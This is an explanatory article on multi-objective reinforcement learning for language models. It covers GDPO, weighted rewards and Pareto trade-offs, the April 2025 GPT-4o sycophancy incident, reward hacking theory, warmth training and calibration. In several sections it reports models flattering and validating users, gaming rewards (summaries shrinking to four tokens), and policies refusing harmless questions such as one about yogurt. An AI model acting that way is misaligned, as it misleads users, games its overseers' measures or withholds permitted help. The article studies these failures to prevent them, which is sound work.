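GDPO doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers, where two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. They say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel, and the policy learns nothing from the group under either method.

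### The full formula

For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, with $K$ rewards and weights $w_k$, GDPO has three steps:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)}{\mathrm{std}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)}, \qquad A^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k^{(i,j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \mu_{batch}}{\sigma_{batch} + \epsilon}$$

The first step normalises each reward within the group of answers to one prompt, and the second merges the results. The third normalises the merged advantages using their mean $\mu_{batch}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{batch}$ across all prompts in the training batch, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. This third step stops advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of the team's training runs failed to converge.

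The third step doesn't bring back the original problem, because it divides every group's advantages by the same number. If a batch contains one pair with advantages of ±0.707 and another with ±1.414, the final values are ±0.55 and ±1.10, so the second pair still counts twice as much.

The first step changes what a weight means. The effective weight on a point of reward $k$ is $w_k$ divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a group has two answers. Answer A is correct (1 point) with a style score of 0.50, and answer B is wrong (0 points) with a style score of 0.52. Under GRPO, A's advantage is +0.707. Under GDPO with equal weights, A gains 0.707 for correctness and loses 0.707 for style. These cancel, so training doesn't favour the correct answer over the wrong one.

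### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, 0 or 1, was for correct output format, and another, from −3 to 3, was for how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and its format score was nearly the same with both.

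A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5 for one test and ±1 for two. When the team tried this on the smaller model, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never used the correct format.

Some of GDPO's gain on this task may come from giving the format reward more relative weight. In a plain sum, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, while GDPO weights the two equally. A GRPO run with a higher weight on format would have helped to show how much of the gain comes from this change.

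The two rewards in the mathematics experiment had the same range. One was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. Each cell shows the accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
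| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10. Even with GDPO, all three models were less accurate than before training.

Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model broke the limit. Length is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the policy maximised the length reward anyway. Giving that reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above the starting model, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over. The new rule raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from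 GRPO to GDPO under the original rewards.

On programming problems, the team used one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short responses, which applied only to fully correct programs. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When the team added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks.

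### Results from other teams

All those rewards came from automatic checks. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) applied GDPO in *BalCapRLa* to graded scores from AI judges, which are closer to attribute ratings. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. On a benchmark for correct and complete captions, the model scored 43.3 before training and 52.0 after GDPO. When the team added up the rewards before normalising, the trained model scored 38.0, which is worse than with no training.

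They also tried leaving out the writing reward. Scores for correctness and usefulness rose slightly, but the captions became nearly twice as long and did much worse in direct comparisons with other captions. A developer who checked only those two scores would have thought the model had improved.

Other results are less favourable to GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards, weighted by hand from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing every test. GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion parameters. Their own method beat both at every size. It keeps the weighted total and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by, so the rewards keep the relative weights the developer chose.

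*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, lists four attempts to use versions of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward that put correctness first. Its explanation for the plain version, which used five rewards, is that normalising each reward separately diluted the signal for correctness, as in the example with the style scores. The logs don't allow a clean comparison, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

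For helpfulness and harmlessness, *GD²PO* (2026) compares GRPO and GDPO with a successor designed to reduce conflicts between rewards. The successor had the highest overall average on both base models. GDPO is therefore reasonable to test when rewards have very different ranges, but a developer shouldn't assume it will beat a well-designed sum of rewards.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

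GDPO still needs someone to choose the weights, because normalising the rewards doesn't determine how much each one should matter. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for training models to judge the safety of AI agents, uses weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for three aspects of a judgement.

Some compromises are also out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways, with these scores out of 10:

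| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

A policy that maximises the weighted sum will never choose the balanced answer, even though neither of the other answers beats it on both attributes. With any pair of weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer scores 4, while either the bold or the timid one scores at least 5. If the balanced answer scored 6 on both attributes, it would win whenever the weight on helpfulness was between 0.4 and 0.6.

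The Pareto front is the set of best available trade-offs. A policy is on it if no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains geometrically why maximising a weighted sum can't reach every part of the front. It amounts to sliding a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) inwards until it touches the front, and the line can't touch the parts that curve inwards.

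GDPO's effective weights change during training, so this result for fixed weights doesn't strictly apply to it, but GDPO has the same bias in this example. If a group contained one answer of each kind, GDPO with equal weights would give the bold and timid answers advantages of +0.13 each and the balanced answer −0.26.

The gap can disappear if only averages matter. A policy that gives the bold answer half the time and the timid one the other half averages 5 on both attributes, which beats the balanced answer's 4. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that weighted sums can reach the whole front when policies can be mixed like this, but a single trained model may not be able to reach it. The mixture is also a poor substitute if one attribute is safety, because half the users get an answer that scores zero on safety. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends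 limits or a strict order of priority in such cases. The limit on harm in *Safe RLHF* is one example.

### When one objective falls as others rise

Training can also fail to reach achievable trade-offs. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) study cases where training on a merged score improves some objectives while others get worse. They count this as interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than random noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improves.

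They compared nine ways of setting weights or combining updates, plus a remedy of their own, but did not test GDPO. In 19 of 30 runs that rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems, the objectives interfered with each other, and accuracy was always the one that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs involved two Qwen2.5 models, while a Qwen3 model usually improved on all three objectives. A Qwen2.5 model trained on accuracy alone finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when all three rewards were weighted equally. Most of the loss therefore came from training on the objectives together.

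The most extreme case was a summarisation task, where the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about four and its coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Its faithfulness score rose, since a four-token summary has little room for errors.

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when this happens. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the change in objective $m$ is approximately

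$$\Delta_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the merged score and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. The covariance is positive if answers with a high merged score also tend to score well on objective $m$. If it is negative, training makes that objective worse. For a weighted sum, it equals $\sum_j w_j \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$.

Suppose the variance of accuracy is 0.04, the variance of conciseness is 0.09, and their covariance is −0.05. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the merged score is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.005, so accuracy falls. Conciseness has a covariance of +0.02 with the merged score, so it rises. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on conciseness, the covariances become +0.004 and +0.006, and both improve.

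The same law suggests why GDPO may help. With two equally weighted rewards, dividing each by its standard deviation makes both covariances proportional to $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. Since $1 + \rho$ can't be negative, neither objective should fall on a given prompt. This no longer holds with unequal weights or more than two rewards. The argument also treats each prompt separately, and accuracy still dropped early in training in GDPO's mathematics runs. One likely reason is that when every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, only length distinguishes the attempts, so the model learns to answer briefly and then does so on other problems too.

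The law explains a single step better than a whole run. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and failed to improve. But on the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially if the model rarely produces the best answer at first.

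Their remedy, COVER, tracks a moving average $\bar{c}_m$ of how closely each objective's reward follows the current update. If this falls below a target $c_m^*$, the method raises the objective's weight:

$$\ln w_m \leftarrow \ln w_m + \alpha \max(0,\, c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. The best target raised final accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. But that target was so high that accuracy never reached it, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, up to 74% of the total. In effect, the developer had chosen accuracy as the priority and the method phased that choice in. A target within the usual range of the covariance made no clear difference, and COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summaries.

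### Which weightings to train on

A developer may not want a single set of reward weights, since a companion app and a health service need different ones. Lee and colleagues train one model to follow weights written into the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training covers many weightings, and the developer has to decide which ones to use most often.

No fixed choice worked everywhere. Of three that the team tried, concentrating on nearly even weightings was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps adjusting the choice:

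$$\max_\theta \min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_k w_k J_k(\theta, w)\Big]$$

$J_k(\theta, w)$ is the average reward on objective $k$ when the policy, with parameters $\theta$, is given weighting $w$. The distribution $p$ determines how often each weighting appears. One update shifts $p$ towards weightings where the policy's reward is currently lowest, and the next trains the policy on weightings drawn from $p$.

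The team used Llama 2 7B and a dataset of mostly harmful requests to compare MAESTRO with four other methods that take less compute than training a separate model for each weighting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's merged reward on its worst weighting was 0.76, while the best alternative's was 0.41. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models.

Better coverage of the weightings can't correct a faulty attribute score. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, policies told to prioritise harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the harmlessness reward model scored such refusals highly. A different reward model, held out of training, penalised them.

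The choice of weightings also matters little when objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues measured conflict by taking pairs of answers from a model trained for neither objective and counting how often two reward models scored the same answer higher. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Those for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on 44%, which is close to chance. When scores are nearly independent, many answers do well on both, so one policy can pursue both objectives.

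MAESTRO lost most of its advantage on the summaries, and its lowest reward across the weightings was below that of the best alternative. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A developer can check how closely two rewards agree on existing answers before paying to train for many weightings. The check would probably show almost no trade-off to control between attributes that overlap as much as correctness and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2.

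## GPT-4o in April 2025: what happens when an attribute is left out

GDPO and similar methods balance attributes that a developer has chosen to score. If an attribute has no score of its own, only the other scores protect it, and that protection can weaken unnoticed. OpenAI believes this is roughly what happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

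### The new reward signal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May.

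The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. Some changed how the model used memory and newer data, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

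Such ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have 10% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.53. If user ratings have 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.59 to 0.54, even though the primary signal still favours the honest one.

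### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI's usual evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' impressions, and it went with the test results, which it later called the wrong decision.

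OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, how the tests came out, which test was missing and why it launched anyway. It is less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have played a part", and considers it likely that user ratings amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct check would have been to train the same update again without the new signal, but neither account reports such an experiment.

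Employees' accounts are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of the reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, describes a version called "HH" that did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it. If the reporting is right, OpenAI had detected the problem and gave the warning too little weight.

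OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight and to offer a choice of default personalities.

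### Why optimisation sacrifices what it doesn't reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete rewards. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot gets a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all increase at once. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum value, $b_k$.

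Their first theorem covers the case where optimisation settles at a final state $s^*$. For every attribute $k$ that the proxy leaves out,

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards. This would increase the proxy score, so the robot would not have finished optimising.

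Suppose a developer has 4 units of effort to share among helpfulness, tone, appropriate refusal and calibration. The value of each attribute is the square root of the effort it gets, so returns diminish, and the total value is

$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \sqrt{e_3} + \sqrt{e_4}$$

The best split is 1 unit each, which gives a total of 4. If the reward leaves out calibration, the other three attributes get 1.33 units each and calibration gets none. The total falls to $3 \times \sqrt{1.33} \approx 3.46$, a loss of 13%. But the combined value of the three rewarded attributes rises from 3 to 3.46, so a developer who measures only those sees a 15% improvement.

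The loss is limited here because the worst that can happen to calibration is that it contributes nothing. If neglecting it did active harm worth −2, the total would be 1.46. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off than any level they name:

- The set of possible states with at least a given value is always closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
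- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the first condition. The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes are rewarded.

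### Teachers, builders and language models

Economists studied this problem in people long before it arose in language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989, a school in South Carolina had already caught a teacher passing test answers to her students to improve her own rating.

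Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large the bonus should be when an employer can measure only the first of two tasks. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ are all 1, the best rate is 0.5 when the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ = 0.5) and 1.5 when they help each other ($C_{12}$ = −0.5).

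Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example in which the best bonus is zero. A builder's punctuality is easy to measure, but their attention to detail isn't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into being punctual. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, language models have abilities and habits from earlier training, which the KL penalty on drift helps preserve.

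Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a paper from March 2026, apply this theory to language models. They treat the policy as if it gave attribute $i$ the weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the reward covers attribute } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the developer values attribute $i$, $r_i$ is the attribute's weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the policy's behaviour is driven by the reward rather than by values the policy has already learned. Wang and Huang prove that the policy does not divide its effort in the best way, and that omitted attributes get too little effort or, at most, the right amount.

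Their formula shows how much a small weight on calibration can help in the example with 4 units of effort. Suppose every $w_i$ is 1 and the three rewarded attributes also have $r_i = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on calibration | Effort on calibration | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

Giving calibration a quarter of its proper weight recovers almost half of the loss, and giving it half recovers 78%. A developer could equally be using a rough calibration label and including it in the reward at reduced weight. This suggests that a rough label for a neglected attribute can help more than a better label for one that is already covered. The square root exaggerates the effect, though, because it makes the first bit of effort extremely productive.

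In the same framework, sycophancy can arise even when the reward covers accuracy. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward gives user satisfaction more weight relative to accuracy than the developer intended.

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium", but they don't prove that the loss must be large. Their proof also assumes, beyond their axioms, that the policy behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of this kind. Their argument about AI agents may matter more for labelling budgets. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools, and each pair can interact in its own way. If the number of things worth checking grows this fast and spending on evaluation doesn't, the share a developer checks approaches zero.

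### When an omission costs less

Leaving out an attribute does less harm when work on the others also improves it. Suppose each unit of effort on helpfulness also provides a quarter of a unit for calibration, perhaps because checking facts reveals gaps in the model's knowledge. The best possible total is then about 4.16. Rewarding only the other three attributes gives 4.04, so leaving out calibration lowers the total by 3% instead of 13%. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but note that some remains unless the link is perfect.

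Optimisation can also stop before the omission does much harm. Suppose the policy starts with 0.5 units of effort on each rewarded attribute and 2.5 on calibration, for a total value of 3.70. Training on the three rewarded attributes moves effort towards them, and the total rises to 4 when every attribute has 1 unit. Further training lowers the total, but it doesn't fall below its starting value until calibration has less than 0.08 units left. Stopping at the right time requires some measurement of the omitted attribute.

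Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whichever attributes currently matter most. This guarantees an improvement for small steps, provided that the robot reduces omitted attributes only to benefit the rewarded ones. The second is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain.

Blocking a launch when a sycophancy test gets worse is a practical approximation of the second remedy. It needs only enough labelled examples for a test, usually far fewer than training requires. But somebody still has to think of the attribute first. A written list of criteria can also omit an attribute, and overconfidence can go unnoticed too if nobody checks for it.

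### Training models to sound warmer

An answer can in principle become friendlier without changing its content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether this makes tone safe to train separately. They took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten answers.

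The team tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They used 500 questions for each subject except conspiracy theories, which had 125. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

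The researchers also added personal statements or wrong beliefs to the same questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
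| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the estimates suggest that sycophancy explains only part of the problem. Warm models had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher even when the user stated no belief to agree with, about two thirds of the gap when the user stated a wrong belief.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new data, so the team also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 7 points.

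The control is strong evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but it is less clear which part. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so some of the training may have taught agreement directly. They checked only 50 rewritten answers for changes in content. A developer who trained for friendliness but not validation might lose less accuracy.

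The theorem about omitted attributes doesn't fully explain this result, because adding a friendly phrase takes almost no effort away from getting a fact right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, so training a model on one also teaches it some of the other. If so, an attribute can deteriorate simply because it is correlated with the one being trained.

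Common benchmarks would mostly not have shown the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A budget for tone labels therefore needs to include accuracy tests in which users are sad or mistaken. These tests are fairly easy to build, because a developer can add standard sentences to questions whose answers are already known.

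### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Researchers now have many tests for the attribute that OpenAI's launch process lacked. Three common ones measure quite different behaviours:

- **SycEval** asks questions with known answers, then challenges the model with increasingly forceful rebuttals, from simple disagreement to citations. It measures how often the model abandons a correct answer.
- **The Perez tests** describe a user's background and beliefs, then ask for the model's position on a question of politics, philosophy or AI research. Agreeing with the user half the time is neutral.
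- **ELEPHANT** uses requests for personal advice, including Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong. It measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

Newer tests use longer conversations. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) counts how many turns of pressure it takes to change a model's position and how often the position changes, and *SPINE* (2026) also measures sycophancy under sustained pressure. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests for failing to separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. Developers need this distinction to reduce sycophancy without making the model cold. Stubbornness is another risk, since a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting rebuttals. SycEval therefore also records how often pushback leads a model to correct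 a wrong answer.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the three common tests to find out when in training sycophancy appears. They studied three small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent, with the first column of scores measured after fine-tuning on example answers and the second after training on preference pairs.

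| Test | Model | After example answers | After preference pairs | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
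| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. This counts against the common view that people's preferences are the main source of sycophancy. It doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, because none of these models trained on live ratings from users. Preferences may also have influenced these models earlier, since larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

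The largest increase in the table came after preference training. OLMo 3's score on the Perez tests rose by 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a computer could check. This would be consistent with optimising for correctness at the expense of independence of opinion, but Tülu 3's score rose by only 1.5 points in a similar stage.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. Example answers and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. A developer who labels sycophancy only in preference pairs would leave most of the relevant training data unchecked.

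## Calibration: an attribute that raters' preferences do not measure

Raters can often recognise a flattering answer, but calibration is harder to label because it's a property of many answers taken together. A model that says it is 60% sure and turns out to be wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, since four in ten such answers should be wrong. A rater who compares two answers can say which is warmer or clearer, but can't tell whether either is too confident without knowing the truth. Even knowing the truth about one pair reveals very little about the model's calibration.

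### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bands, $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first band and 0 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

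A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, but that confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Confident wording earns better ratings

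In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another rated overall quality, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. In cautious answers, they reported more errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer than usual. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may naturally sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters were rewarding assertiveness, but a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to favour it.

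In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this bias in reward models. They added random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. When two answers differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident one higher, even if the answer was bad. One of these models, ArmoRM, has separate scores for honesty and truthfulness, so including attributes with those names isn't enough to prevent the bias.

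The effect on policies is less clear. Leng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, on six datasets with two prompting methods. Llama's calibration error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, but a model can lower its error just by becoming more accurate. On school mathematics with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 98% before training and nearly 100% after.

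Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 27.1 for the leading model. On school mathematics, the leading model scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time.

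Fein and colleagues mostly removed this penalty by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones and subtracting it. This brought each model's average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. They needed only about 500 examples from most datasets. But a reward model that tolerates hedging still gives a policy no information about how often its answers are right. The experiment also used only one stock phrase and didn't train any policies.

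### The Brier score

To train calibration directly, developers need a penalty that is lowest when the model reports its confidence honestly. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$(q-a)^2$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always states 90% confidence, its penalty is 0.01 when it's right and 0.81 when it's wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it always states 60% confidence, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

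If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states. The first is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model is honest.

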